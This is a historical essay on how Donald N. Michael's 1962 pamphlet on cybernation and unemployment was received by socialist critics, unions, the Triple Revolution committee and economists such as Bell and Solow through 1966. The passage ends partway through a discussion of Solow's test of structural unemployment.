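# The Reception of Donald N. Michael's Cybernation Warning, 1962 to 1966

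## What Michael's pamphlet said in January 1962

Donald N. Michael's *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest* is a January 1962 pamphlet of just under fifty pages on how computers and automatic machinery would affect work and democratic government in the United States over the following twenty years. The Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions (the Center), a research organization in Santa Barbara, California, published it. Michael, a social psychologist, expected the machines to displace factory workers, clerks and middle managers, and doubted that the country would notice in time to do much about it.

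The country already had an unemployment problem. The unemployment rate was a little over 4 per cent before the recession of 1957–58. It stayed above that level during the recovery, and a second recession began in 1960. By February 1961, when Time's *The Automation Jobless* appeared, 5.4 million people were out of work, and Labor Secretary Arthur Goldberg had just set up a group to find out how much of this machines had caused. Many labor experts blamed automation for a good part of it, but Time conceded that nobody had yet separated the jobs lost to technology from those lost to the business slump.

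Politicians had taken up the subject too. John F. Kennedy had called the problems of automation national problems while he was a senator running for president, in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at the AFL-CIO Convention* (1960). On February 14, 1962, a few weeks after the pamphlet came out, a reporter asked him about a Labor Department estimate that machines replaced about 1.8 million jobholders a year. Kennedy replied, in *The President's News Conference* (1962), that the country had to find 25,000 new jobs every week for ten years to employ both displaced workers and newcomers. He called maintaining full employment while automation was replacing men "the major domestic challenge, really, of the sixties", and he said that a growing economy could absorb the displaced. The better-known version of the quotation, about "finding work" for men, is a paraphrase that appears in *The Economics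 of Cybernation* (Mattick, 1962).

The two official numbers are inconsistent. At 25,000 a week, the economy would add 1.3 million jobs a year, fewer than the 1.8 million supposedly eliminated by automation, and people leaving school would need jobs too. Both sides of the debate commonly used loose figures like these.

Michael coined *cybernation* to mean automation and computers taken together. He based the word on "cybernetics", the mathematician Norbert Wiener's name for the study of communication and control in men and machines. Michael used *automation* alone to mean machines that do sensing and physical tasks by themselves, though other people often used the word for computers as well. *Technological unemployment* is joblessness that arises when machines replace workers faster than new work appears. *Structural unemployment* is joblessness that persists because workers' skills or locations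 do not match the jobs on offer. *Productivity* means output per man-hour, which both sides used to measure the pace of technological change. *Aggregate demand* is total spending in the economy, and most leading economists of the time attributed the level of unemployment to it.

Michael was not one of those economists. The trade magazine Computers and Automation (1962), which reprinted the whole pamphlet in March under the name "Donald N. Michaels", introduced him as director of planning and programs at the Peace Research Institute in Washington and a former consultant to UNESCO, the Defense Department and NASA. The 1950s entries in Selin and Collyns's bibliography, *Donald N. Michael Publications*, cover civilian behavior under atomic attack, learning from instructional films, and public attitudes to space flight. The bibliography also lists a 1961 Brookings Institution report on what peaceful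 space activities might mean for human affairs, but no title before 1962 concerns employment.

### Why firms and governments would cybernate

Michael began by arguing that the new machines were probably so different in degree from earlier labor-saving machines as to be different in kind. One reason was that engineers no longer had to copy a worker's task. In his example, a builder who wanted to automate would be more likely to redesign the house so that it needed no bricklaying than to use an automatic bricklayer. The other reason was that machines had begun to learn. He quoted Wiener on a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He expected that within two decades, machines outside the laboratory would do original thinking as well as most "middle-level people" did.

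The pressure to install cybernated systems came from competition. A firm that cybernated successfully could usually undersell one that still paid people, so its rivals had to follow. The same probably held between nations, and Europe and the Soviet Union were already well under way. Managers also liked having fewer employees, which meant fewer union negotiations and fewer overlong coffee breaks. Computers gave executives current information and let a company put its plants wherever materials or labor were cheapest and control them from somewhere else. The federal government, with its masses of data, already used 524 computers and was the biggest customer for more. Michael saw little chance of anybody stopping, because each firm was doing what its position required, even if nobody wanted unemployment.

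Michael expected the United States, a country of roughly 180 million, to add 80 million people in twenty years. That is growth of more than 40 per cent, but he expected the labor force to grow by only 20 per cent, so machines would have to supply the extra output. This reason fits poorly with the rest because it suggests a coming shortage of workers more than a glut, and Michael never reconciled the two.

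### Which jobs would go

For factory work, Michael relied mainly on industry figures from the Time article. Chemical companies had cut production jobs by 3 per cent since 1956 while output rose 27 per cent, or about 31 per cent more output per production worker. Steelmakers needed 17,000 fewer men to run their plants at full capacity than in 1955, though capacity had grown by a fifth. Car makers employed 746,000 people in 1955 and 614,000 in November 1960. The car figure is weak evidence, since it compares a boom year with a month of recession. The chemical and steel figures are stronger evidence, because a slump cannot explain why fewer men were needed for more output. Unions also reported 1.5 million fewer blue-collar jobs in manufacturing over six years, and automatic elevators had displaced 40,000 operators in New York alone.

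Michael expected Black workers to suffer most. Their steadiest jobs had been on the docks and in factories and mines, which were now being automated, and biased hiring and poor schooling kept them out of many other jobs.

Michael argued that service industries would cybernate too, turn into self-service, or disappear. This was his answer to the standard claim in 1962 that they would hire the workers factories let go. The Bell telephone companies had handled 50 per cent more calls over ten years with 10 per cent more staff. Macy's was trying out a vending machine that sold 36 different items. His most striking example was the Census Bureau, which used fifty statisticians in 1960 for tabulations that had required 4,100 in 1950.

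That last comparison, a drop of 82 to 1, has no footnote. A drop is believable, because computers processed nearly all the 1960 data, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About the 1960 Decennial Census*. But the bureau also made greater use of sampling, and putting questions to only a quarter of households saved nearly 75 per cent of what processing would otherwise have cost. Sampling may therefore explain some of the drop, though it is hard to say how much.

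Michael's evidence on middle management was itself a forecast. He quoted at length from a 1958 *Harvard Business Review* article by Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, who predicted that computers would let top executives take back the planning, while many of the jobs below them became routine and lost pay and status. He then considered where displaced managers might go. Firms without computers would soon have to buy them too, as would government. A few managers could move into top management, those with the talent could go into sales, and the adaptable could take posts overseas. He did not say how many managers had already lost their jobs this way.

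Doctors, lawyers and other professionals were safer for the time being, and many worked 60 hours a week or more. Michael doubted that this helped anyone else, because their work required long training and, in his view, abilities that only a small part of the population had.

### Not hired rather than fired

The conquest in the subtitle is silent because much of it happens without dismissals. One of the chief effects of cybernation, Michael wrote, "is not to hire rather than to fire". Time had headed its article "Not Fired, Just Not Hired". A company buys the machines, its business grows, and it leaves vacancies unfilled. People who would have been hired in earlier years lose out, above all the young. The Labor Department expected 26 million adolescents to look for work in the Sixties. If existing patterns held, 30 per cent of adolescents would drop out of school, and about 30 per cent of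 such dropouts were already unemployed.

Michael then explained why the government would react too late. Firms adopt the machines one at a time, in different industries and towns, so the first ill effects look like local misfortunes. Changes in foreign markets and general business conditions make the cause even harder to identify. By the time anyone can confidently blame cybernation, "the equipment will be in and operating". To go back, a firm would have to pay to remove it and rebuild the old system, and no firm would do that without knowing that its competitors were doing the same.

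This is the most original part of the pamphlet and also the hardest to check. If the harm is invisible at first, a year without mass layoffs is not evidence against the theory. Some evidence can still test it, because young people whom nobody hires still look for work and appear in the youth unemployment figures. Michael's numbers on dropouts therefore bear on his thesis more directly than the list of shrinking industries does. But he did not have a trend. The *New York Times* labor reporter A. H. Raskin, whom he quoted on this point, noted that teenagers always had more unemployment than their elders, so a high rate in 1961 could not by itself show that machines were the cause.

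The pamphlet's sources are thin for such large claims. None of its 22 footnotes cites an economist's study of employment. Ten cite newspapers or news magazines, and three of those cite the same Time article. Another three cite union officials' testimony at congressional hearings, which Michael used mostly to describe machines: a lathe that replaced its own worn tools, a clothing chain's stock-control system, and the Macy's vending machine.

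### Retraining, shorter hours and public works

Michael again relied on journalists for his discussion of retraining. Max Horton, Michigan's director of employment security, had asked in Time how retrainable the unskilled unemployed were, when two-thirds of them had not finished high school, and whether any job would be waiting afterwards. A new California retraining program had drawn 100 applicants in six months. Michael wrote that the problem seemed "insuperable" for displaced service workers, since nobody had proposed what they should be trained for. Yet a few pages earlier, while arguing that middle managers were the hard case, he had allowed that "perhaps the bulk" of displaced factory and service workers could train for other jobs with little or no loss of status. The two passages contradict each other, and a reader could fairly quote either.

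Michael thought shorter hours at the same pay would help only when a machine let fewer people do much the same task. If ten men could now do the work of fifteen, the fifteen could share it and go on earning and spending. They could not share it if the machine abolished the task or the new work needed different talents, which he expected to become the usual case. He was even more doubtful about moving the unemployed to other regions, where there might be no jobs either, and he mentioned early retirement, emigration and a lower birth rate without much conviction.

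Michael viewed public works more favorably than the other proposals. He wrote that there was plenty of public work to do, and that it was "not impossible" that a well-organized program would stimulate the economy enough for private employers to reabsorb a substantial portion of the work force. Machines would reduce the number of workers on any one task, but the total number of tasks might still equal or exceed the number of people available. This is a large concession, and in effect an argument about aggregate demand. But the program would require continuous central planning of the money, the projects and their locations. Without that, the government might have to support part of the population indefinitely, and businessmen who had promoted cybernation in the name of free enterprise would have helped to undermine free enterprise. Mattick, a Marxist critic, took public works to be Michael's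 own recommendation, which slightly overstates Michael's position, because he ended the discussion by saying that he did not know whether any of the proposals would be adequate.

Michael's survey of solutions omits the remedy that most economists would have put first, cutting taxes to raise spending. Kennedy's *Statement by the President on Receiving Report on Automation* reproduces the recommendations of his labor-management advisory committee. Like Michael's survey, they include retraining, planning for public works and possible cuts in working time, but they add monetary and fiscal measures, including tax reductions, to stimulate business and employment.

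Michael devoted a short section to a moratorium on cybernation and rejected the idea, arguing that scientific research depended on computers and that the country could not compete abroad without them. He still thought some control over who cybernated, and when, was "going to be necessary," but he could not see who would exercise it. Regulatory agencies had a record of timidity, and companies that agreed among themselves to hold back would break the antitrust laws.

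### Decisions that voters could not judge

Beyond the loss of jobs, Michael feared that government use of computers might shrink effective public opinion to the few people who could follow "the battles of the computers". He thought government had to use computers because nothing else could handle the data fast enough for timely action. But only the government could afford the surveys and the machines on that scale, and only people who knew the assumptions inside a program could fully understand its results. Even if opposition parties got the raw data, their own machines and the government's programs, he wrote, most citizens still could not tell which of two competing programs was better. He already saw this problem in military policy, where computer-based war games produced probabilities from programmed assumptions that some officers did not fully grasp.

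Michael also worried that planners would attend only to what a computer could process. He said that planners for survival after a nuclear attack studied the parts of the problem that computers could handle and neglected psychology and social organization. He had worked in this field for years, which gives the complaint some weight, but he cited nothing to support it. He did see one possible benefit. Because statistical models need long periods to work themselves out, they might push government toward longer-range planning.

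### A conditional forecast

The pamphlet doesn't forecast an unemployment rate for any year, though later critics often responded to it as a prediction of mass unemployment. Its closest thing to a dated claim about jobs is that in twenty years, other things being equal, machines will be doing most of the routine tasks that machines can do, which is almost true by definition. The critics had reason to find the pamphlet alarming, however, because Michael also expected that "a large portion" of the people, which he never quantified, would work in public jobs that the government would keep from being automated to prevent serious unemployment.

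The forecast rests on five assumptions, which Michael put in a footnote on the first page of the text. He assumed that international relations would stay much as they were; that weapons industries would keep a major share of the economy; that other technologies, including psychology and medicine, would produce major discoveries; that cities and population would go on growing as before; and that social attitudes and public and private goals would not change in any major way. The fifth matters most because Michael held that any workable combination of remedies would need a considerable change in the attitudes of Congress and the taxpayers, and he had assumed no major change of that kind.

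## The first readers, the unions and the Triple Revolution memorandum, 1962 to 1964

The Center gave away single copies of the pamphlet, sold additional ones and put no restrictions on reprinting. The pamphlet went into a second printing in March 1962. That month Computers and Automation reprinted it in full and put the title on its front cover. Selin and Collyns list another full reprint the same year, in a Vintage anthology on automation, and partial reprints in 1964, including one in a Senate subcommittee's readings on manpower. Michael also gave a Voice of America lecture on automation in 1963 and wrote about jobs in an automated world for the magazine of the National Council of Jewish Women. The number of readers can't be determined because the number of copies printed is unknown.

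The Center had good connections to the press. Henry Luce, editor-in-chief of Time, was one of its consultants. The editor of the Miami News and the publisher of Newsday sat on the board of its parent, the Fund for the Republic. Even so, newspaper articles from 1962 and 1963 that name the pamphlet are hard to find, and the clearest evidence of early readers is in small magazines. *Toward Full Employment*, a Harvard Crimson editorial from March 1963, covered the same subjects, including automation, the next twenty years and the uses of leisure, without mentioning Michael. It said the country needed 80,000 new jobs a week, more than three times Kennedy's figure from a year earlier.

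### Dissent and New Politics

The democratic socialist magazine *Dissent* reviewed the pamphlet in 1962 under the title *Cybernation: The Trauma that Awaits Us*. Kennedy had recently objected when electrical workers won a 25-hour week. The reviewer called him naive, arguing that the real question would soon be whether industrial workers had any hours of work at all. The reviewer conceded that this might be too extreme and asked instead how many millions would lose their jobs, and in how many industries. Michael had given no such number, and he foresaw protected public jobs, which are a bleak prospect but not mass joblessness. The reviewer also called Michael's data "authoritative", which was too generous because much of it came from news magazines.

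Paul Mattick's article in New Politics, another socialist magazine, is the much more thorough of the two. He accepted that automation in a competitive economy would cause unemployment if Michael was right about the machines, but he doubted that firms could afford to install them on the scale Michael imagined.

He began with the fact that machines had always displaced workers without stopping the growth of the work force. Sixteen million Americans had been out of work in the Great Depression, before automation. He thought that whether displaced workers found new jobs depended on capital formation, the rate at which firms added to their plant and equipment. When it was rapid, expanding production absorbed the workers whom machines displaced. Renault had automated heavily after the war and employed three times as many workers as before. Western Europe and the United States were both automating,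 but the labor force was rising in Western Europe and declining in the United States, so automation alone could not explain American unemployment.

Mattick then turned to the supply of capital. He took from the economist Simon Kuznets a distinction between potential technological change, meaning everything inventors offer, and the part that firms put to use. Kuznets thought that limited capital and entrepreneurial ability kept the second well below the first. He expected technological change to speed up over the following decades, but feared that private savings would not cover the investment it needed. Mattick added that completing cybernation would require replacing most existing equipment, which would take generations.

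In 1963 the University of Chicago economist Yale Brozen estimated that automating American manufacturing as fully as the technology then allowed would cost $2.5 trillion, a figure Robert L. Cunningham later quoted in the conservative journal Modern Age. Manufacturers were spending about $15 billion a year on plant and equipment, so the job would take about 167 years even if they spent all of that money on automation, though Brozen said two centuries. The estimate supports Mattick on complete automation. It is weaker evidence about unemployment, because a firm can lay off many workers without automating completely and machines could become cheaper.

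Mattick pointed out that automation had raised the capital equipment per production worker by five or ten times in some industries, such as chemicals. Owners measure profit against all of that capital, so if profits did not grow along with it, even firms with the money to automate further had no incentive to do so. Firms turned to cybernation because returns were low, but low returns also limited how many machines they could buy.

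Unemployment would then raise the cost of government, which the private economy had to fund. In 1961 American governments at all levels collected $143.6 billion in taxes and spent $149.8 billion, including $41.2 billion on unemployment and social welfare. Mattick thought that a doubling of unemployment could roughly double this welfare spending and so cancel much of what firms had gained from the machines. This is his weakest calculation, because welfare spending includes items such as old-age pensions, which don't double when unemployment does. Unemployment plausibly has the kind of effect he described, but he greatly overstated its size.

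He did not think shorter hours at the same pay would solve the problem, because employers bought the machines to cut wage costs and would have no reason to buy them if the wage bill stayed the same. He thought 20 million unemployed was possible in theory, but that in practice political movements would force a change in the economy or in how it shared out work. He concluded that extensive cybernation was unlikely under capitalism, though unemployment would probably keep growing, more slowly than the technology allowed.

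Mattick also accused Michael of "the fetishism of technology". The phrase adapts Marx's term for treating relations between people as powers belonging to things. In Mattick's reading, Michael let machines determine what society must become, when people could change society and make the machines useful to them. The charge has some basis, since Michael's last pages mostly ask how people will adapt. But it looks stronger partly because Mattick cut a quotation. He reported Michael as holding that the answer "must be found elsewhere than in a moratorium", but left out the condition before those words, "If we insist on this framework". By this framework Michael meant a world guided by science and its technology, in which the country chose to go on competing. Michael's account of why firms automate also concerns competition between them, a social relation that Marxists usually emphasize.

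### What the unions asked for

Union leaders had good reason to read the pamphlet, because Michael warned that automation threatened the power of some of the largest unions. He thought the blue-collar work force might shrink enough to weaken them "irreparably" before the government saw any crisis. He also used testimony by Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers. Yet no leading American union official appears to have answered him in print, though union leaders were already arguing about automation in their own terms.

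Reuther said that the country had to create "a new DuPont every week" just to hold employment steady. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, wanted the government to build the schools, hospitals and other public works the country lacked. The Harvard Crimson reported the federation's estimate that this would employ ten million men for twenty years at a cost of $10 billion a year. That is only $1,000 per man per year for both wages and materials. The number of jobs is far too high unless private builders or local governments were to pay most of the cost.

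Unions also defended the jobs their members already had. The Crimson's editors mentioned a newspaper dispute, a dock strike and a threatened railroad walkout, which had revived complaints about featherbedding, the practice of keeping workers whom an employer no longer needs. The electricians instead shared out the work through a 25-hour week. The International Association of Machinists tried a third approach, working with an employer. In February 1962, as Computers and Automation reported, U.S. Industries promised to pay "dues" on each automated machine it sold or leased. The money would go to a foundation it was setting up with the union to study retraining and help displaced workers. The dues would be $25 to $1,000 a machine, for one year only. The company's TransfeRobot, one of the machines in Michael's pamphlet, cost $2,500. The dues might pay for studies, but they were small compared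 with a displaced worker's lost wages.

To explain why unionists felt so strongly, Ben Seligman, research director of the Retail Clerks International Association, cited the Commissioner of Labor Statistics in *Automation and the Unions* (1965). The Commissioner had observed that most unions were in the industries where technology had hit hardest and new jobs were fewest. Union leaders could therefore be right about their own members but wrong about the economy as a whole. Seligman reported that the Labor Department expected computers to eliminate 200,000 manufacturing jobs a year, while some private observers put the annual loss across the economy at two million. At the higher rate, he wrote, the work force would vanish by 1999. That calculation is correct for an economy of about 70 million jobs, but only if no new jobs are created.

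The fullest known discussion of the pamphlet in the labor press appeared in a West German trade-union monthly in February 1963. Its New York correspondent, Günther Eckstein, summarized the pamphlet in *Brief aus New York*, pairing it with another of the Center's free pamphlets, on the decline of American unions, by the research director of the textile workers' union. Eckstein found Michael's study somewhat sketchy but thought it raised important points. His main complaint was that Michael had given shorter working hours one brief and inadequate paragraph and ranked them with such partial remedies as birth control and early retirement. The complaint is fair about the length, but Eckstein did not address Michael's argument that workers cannot share a task that machines have eliminated.

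James Boggs, a Black auto worker in Detroit, was using the word *cybernation* in Michael's sense by 1963, though he may not have read the pamphlet and his conclusions were quite different. Boggs thought the unions were wasting their time demanding a shorter week, retraining, tax cuts and defense contracts, because all of these demands were based on the idea that people must work to live. He wanted society to recognize a right to a full life whether a person worked or not. In 1964 he signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, which made nearly the same demand of the president.

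### The Triple Revolution memorandum

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on the economy, with copies to the Labor Secretary and the leaders of Congress. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, three men had prepared it: W. H. Ferry, vice-president of the Fund for the Republic; Gerard Piel, publisher of Scientific American; and the economist Robert Theobald.

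The title refers to changes in weapons, human rights and production. Nuclear weapons could destroy civilization but could no longer win a war. People worldwide were demanding full human rights, and the civil rights movement was the American part of this demand. Combining computers with automated, self-regulating machines was creating a system of "almost unlimited productive capacity" that needed less and less labor. This last change, the cybernation revolution, takes up most of the memorandum. The committee connected it with civil rights by arguing that Black Americans were seeking steady jobs just as those jobs were disappearing.

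The committee's central argument was that government had to find another way to distribute income, because the link between jobs and incomes had become the main brake on production. In its account, most people in an industrial economy can buy goods because they have jobs. As machines take over production, displaced workers fall back on unemployment insurance and relief, and become what the committee called "minimum consumers". Factories then don't make the goods these people would have bought, which costs other workers their jobs too, and poverty persists next to idle machinery.

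Much of this is an argument about aggregate demand. But if poor people with more money would buy more goods, and making those goods would employ more people, then a tax cut or higher public spending might restore the jobs, as most economists believed. The committee therefore also needed to claim that machines would fill most of the new openings. Theobald and Boggs made that claim in a footnote dissenting from the program of public works and other measures. They thought the program suited the old economy of scarcity. The other signers wanted the program but conceded that it would be deceptive to present it as likely to produce full employment.

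The evidence was mixed in quality:

- Output per man-hour had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year on average from 1961 to 1963, faster than the postwar average. But productivity usually climbs quickly as an economy comes out of a recession, so three years that followed one are a poor basis for announcing a new era.
- Only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 had come from private industry "through its own efforts". The committee did not explain how it decided which private jobs to leave out.
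- Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent throughout the Sixties. It stood at around 15 per cent for teenagers and 30 per cent for Black teenagers. These are the strongest figures, since they fit Michael's point that the harm would fall first on people whom nobody hired, though a general shortage of demand would also hurt the young most.
- More than eight million people wanted work, against an official count of four million, because many had given up looking. The committee called its number a reasonable estimate and gave no calculation for it. It did point to a falling share of people in the labor force, which is a sensible place to look for hidden unemployment, but it gave no figures for that either.

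The memorandum's main demand was "an unqualified commitment" to give every individual and family an adequate income as a matter of right. This income would replace unemployment insurance, relief and the rest of what the committee called a patchwork. The memorandum did not set an amount for the income or estimate its cost.

For each year of the transition, the committee proposed training 100,000 more teachers, building as many as a million low-cost homes, and spending at least $2 billion on public works. It also wanted rapid transit, public power, a more redistributive tax system, and planning agencies under democratic control. The government would use its licensing power to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation. Unions were to bargain for people who had lost their jobs, organize the unemployed, and gain a voice in how their pension funds were invested. The committee estimated that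 each billion dollars of public works would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs. At that rate, $2 billion would employ at most 400,000 people, a twentieth of the eight million it believed were looking for work or had given up looking.

### Who signed, and what they took from Michael

The letter to Johnson carries 26 names and the list at the end of the printed memorandum has 34, but Michael's name is on neither. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the socialist leader Norman Thomas, the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin, Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin of Students for a Democratic Society, and Irving Howe and Michael Harrington, both editors of Dissent. The economist Gunnar Myrdal added that he agreed broadly but not entirely. Seligman and Ralph Helstein, the president of the packinghouse workers, came from the unions, so at least one American union president had endorsed a warning about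 cybernation by 1964, even if he had not answered Michael's. Dissent also named the industrial engineer Seymour Melman as a signer, but he is missing from both printed lists.

The committee had close ties to the Center. Ferry was an officer of the Center's parent organization, and two other signers, Pauling and the retired chemical manufacturer Irving Laucks, were consultants to the Center. The committee also used the Center's post office box in Santa Barbara. "The Triple Revolution" used Michael's word "cybernation" and nearly his definition, but did not mention him.

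The memorandum's strongest claim probably owes more to Ferry than to Michael. The Center published Ferry's pamphlet *Caught on the Horn of Plenty* in January 1962, the same month as Michael's. Mattick quoted its prediction that there would soon "not be enough jobs of the conventional kind to go around". Michael had been less certain. He thought public works might supply enough tasks, and he treated permanent support for part of the population as a risk if planning failed. The committee saw income without work as the right policy and the start of a better society.

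The two texts differ even more about democracy. Michael feared that computers would leave most citizens unable to judge their government, and he imagined a "governing elite" that the public accepted out of indifference. The committee expected abundance to free people from dull work and make them active citizens. It wanted much more government planning but did not discuss who would understand the planners' computers. When the sociologist Daniel Bell later attacked the memorandum, Michael described his own view as "different, if related".

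### The first reception of the memorandum

Lee White, an assistant special counsel, replied for the White House on April 6. He thanked Ferry, listed what Johnson was already doing about poverty and technological change, and promised "thoughtful consideration", but did not mention the guaranteed income.

The press gave the memorandum far more attention than it had given Michael. Advertising Age printed the full text in April. Cunningham, writing in Modern Age about a year later, counted more than five hundred newspapers and magazines that had carried stories, editorials or discussions. Ferry, one of the memorandum's promoters, had lent Cunningham his clippings, so the count probably comes from Ferry, but the hostile headlines are real. The New York Herald Tribune called its editorial "Just Roll Around Heaven All Day", the Chicago Tribune chose "The More Abundant Hell", and the Wall Street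 Journal chose "Program For A Frightening Future". Most of the scorn was for the guaranteed income. Ferry complained that many readers thought the committee was recommending a life of beer and television on government checks.

Cunningham had a better objection, which was that machines cost money and people who have more always want more, so there would still be work that somebody would pay for. Displaced workers would face an expensive search for new jobs, but he saw no reason for it to end in permanent unemployment. Although he rejected the committee's diagnosis, he found some merit in its remedy, a guaranteed income, for people who were both poor and unable to work, and he preferred it to the existing mixture of welfare programs. He pointed to the "negative income tax" proposed by the free-market economist Milton Friedman, which would pay cash to anyone below a minimum income.

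*Beyond Automation*, published in the socialist magazine Monthly Review in November 1964, criticized the committee from the far left. It essentially accepted the committee's analysis but argued that capitalism could not resolve the conflict between incomes that depended on jobs and machines that eliminated those jobs. Seligman, who was closer to practical politics, wrote in Commentary's *Automation and the State* that Johnson's economic advisers admitted only grudgingly that technology was distorting the labor market, and still relied on investment and consumer demand to create jobs. By March 1965 even Ferry had become more cautious. Manas' *Tough-Minded Men in Flight* (1965) quotes him as conceding that the evidence on cybernation "seems mixed" and noting the "almost universal anguish" that the guaranteed income had caused.

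## The turn against the warning in the press and among economists, 1965 to 1966

In January 1965 several of the largest American magazines and newspapers began criticizing the people who had been warning about automation. Unemployment was dropping below 5 per cent for the first time since 1957, and the economy had added about 1.5 million jobs in a year, so editors had some reason to think the warnings were out of date.

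Charles Silberman of *Fortune* opened "The Real News About Automation" by accusing social scientists of having "wildly and irresponsibly exaggerated" automation's effect on employment. His main evidence was that ten years after computers came into use, no major American industry had a fully automated process or any prospect of one soon. On January 10 the management writer Peter Drucker published "Automation Is Not the Villain" in the *New York Times Magazine*. *Look* told the story of Romie Sears, who lost his job at a Lockheed plant to a machine, studied titanium, and got a better-paid job at another Lockheed plant. Jack Ludwig (1966), who discussed these articles in *Partisan Review*, compared the Sears story to the Fortunate Fall, with the loss of a job in place of the loss of Eden.

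The press did not all turn at once. InfoStory's *The Challenge of Automation, 1965* (2017) recounts that *Newsweek*'s cover story that same month was still about automation eliminating jobs. The story reported that New York had 5,000 fewer elevator operators than in 1960.

### Two million jobs a year, or 187,000

In *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet*, published in the *Detroit Free Press* on February 7, Robinson (1965) wrote that Michael had no "reliable figures" to support his "sweeping proclamation that cybernation means the end of full employment". The criticism about figures is fair, but the description of Michael's claim ignores what the pamphlet said about public works. Robinson held the other side to the same standard, saying that Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz, who believed automation made more jobs than it destroyed, had no meaningful statistics either. He also quoted Daniel Bell,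 a Columbia University sociologist, as saying, "Nobody knows a damn thing about it."

Robinson reported that manufacturers had added more than a million production workers in three years, after cutting nearly 300,000 jobs in the three years before. Output per man-hour had grown by 3.6 per cent a year since 1960, which he considered only slightly faster than the 3.1 per cent a year from 1947 to 1960. Alarmed observers spoke of 1.5 to 2 million jobs destroyed every year, but Labor Department economists put the annual loss in manufacturing at only 187,000.

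That last number covers much less than it appears to. Leon Greenberg of the Bureau of Labor Statistics had explained it in July 1964, in testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964). He studied a sample of about 200 manufacturing industries from 1957 to 1961 (Robinson gave the period as 1950 to 1960). The industries that reduced their production workforce eliminated 1,323,000 production jobs. Greenberg associated 576,000 of these losses with lower output and 747,000, or about 187,000 a year, with higher productivity. The count excludes clerks, managers, miners and farm workers, as well as jobs that one factory eliminated while another in the same industry was hiring.

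The figure of two million has the opposite fault. Greenberg calculated that if private employers had 60 million workers and productivity rose by 3 per cent a year, output had to grow enough to provide another 1.8 million jobs to keep unemployment from increasing. A reporter had put the same figure to Kennedy in 1962, and the estimate of 40,000 a week comes to about the same over a year. Both estimates probably came from this kind of calculation. If so, they count the workers employers could do without if output stood still, and they attribute every gain in efficiency to machines, including gains from better schooling and management.

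Michael had cited the car industry's shrinking work force between 1955 and November 1960 as evidence, so later employment there was a more direct check on his warning. Tom Kleene, a business writer for the *Free Press*, reported that the three big manufacturers employed nearly 800,000 people by 1964. According to his company figures, that was about 74,000 fewer than in 1955, and Chrysler, which he described as badly overstaffed in 1955, accounted for 61,000 of the difference. Much of the decline Michael saw was therefore due to a slump in car sales.

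Seligman, the union economist, replied in *Real News and Automated Villains*, published in Dissent. "The counterattack has started," he began. He thought it curious that *Look*, *Fortune* and the *New York Times* had all published their articles within a few days of one another, and he accused them of distorting facts and misunderstanding the technology. Ludwig was suspicious too, because dozens of such articles had appeared after President Johnson appointed a national commission on automation. Neither man offered evidence of coordination, and falling unemployment is enough to explain the articles. Ludwig made a better point when he said the argument made no progress because one side was asking what full automation could do, while the other answered with what limited automation had done so far.

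### Bell's case

Bell, who served on the new commission, made the fullest case against the warning. His essay "The Bogey of Automation" appeared in The New York Review of Books on August 26, 1965. He aimed it mostly at the Triple Revolution committee, but also at Michael's new book, *The Next Generation*, which tried to identify the social changes and problems the country might face over the next twenty years. Michael predicted in it that within ten to twenty years cybernation would "disrupt the whole labor market, from executives to menials". Bell found the book skimpy, with twelve areas of technology covered in twenty pages.

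Bell disputed the claims that cybernation was a radical break from earlier mechanization, that technological change was accelerating, and that high unemployment proved both. He argued that examples of impressive machines could not settle these questions, because they concerned the whole economy. The only consistent measure available was productivity, which had grown by 2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3 per cent since the war. The largest gain behind this apparent acceleration was on farms, where productivity grew by 5.7 per cent a year as surplus workers left for factory jobs. Bell put the postwar figure for manufacturing at only 2.5 per cent.

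The U.S. Senate testimony supports his point about farms. Outside agriculture, productivity growth rose from 1.9 per cent a year before 1947 to 2.4 per cent after it, so excluding farms halves the acceleration. The testimony supports him less well on factories. Greenberg put postwar productivity growth in manufacturing at 2.7 per cent a year. For production workers alone it was 3.6 per cent, up from 3.1 per cent in 1909–47, and it reached 4.1 per cent from 1957 to 1962. Productivity growth had therefore accelerated somewhat among the blue-collar workers with whom Michael had begun. But the same measure had grown by 5.3 per cent a year in the 1920s without any net loss of working hours, because output had grown just as fast.

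Bell also cited a Labor Department study of 36 large industries. By his account, it found no likelihood of "computerization" in 16 of them and only office uses in another six. The other 14 might use computers to control production, and eight of those were already highly mechanized.

His most memorable evidence was a Civil Service Commission survey of ten federal agencies with 1,325,000 employees. The federal government had automated as heavily as anybody, but computers had displaced only 1,628 people in three years, about one in 800. The agencies reassigned 77 per cent of them at the same level, and no more than 2 per cent, or roughly 33 people, lost their jobs.

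The survey is good evidence against a wave of dismissals. But it counted people who had to leave a post, and Michael worried mainly about people who were never hired. The thousands of statisticians whom the Census Bureau supposedly no longer needed would barely appear in it. Bell himself conceded that banks and telephone companies would keep growing but add fewer jobs than before automation. He saw this as how living standards rise.

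Bell thought slow growth, not automation, was to blame for unemployment. National output had grown by 3.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1957 but by only 3.1 per cent from 1957 to 1962, while the labor force swelled. Coal miners had lost their jobs because oil and natural gas replaced coal, and textile workers had lost theirs because young couples spent their money on houses. Unions complained that the car industry had made as many cars in 1963 as in 1955 with 17 per cent fewer workers. Output per worker had therefore risen by about 2.4 per cent a year, which is not unusual, and the industry shed workers because it wasn't selling more cars.

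### Solow's test of the structural explanation

Bell's argument depended on showing that unemployment was not mainly structural, and for this he relied on Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and another member of the commission. In an article of July 1962, excerpted in *52 Years Ago* (Solow, 2014), Solow had already put automation among the problems that did not seem real to him.

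In lectures in 1964 he tested the structural explanation. If machines were making certain workers unemployable, unemployment should have become more concentrated over time, with wider differences between regions and a more than proportional rise among the unskilled. If total spending was too low, the rates for different groups should have risen roughly together. Bell reported the results in a footnote. Regional differences in unemployment did not widen between 1950 and 1960, and the proportions among occupations and among industries had not changed over ten years either.

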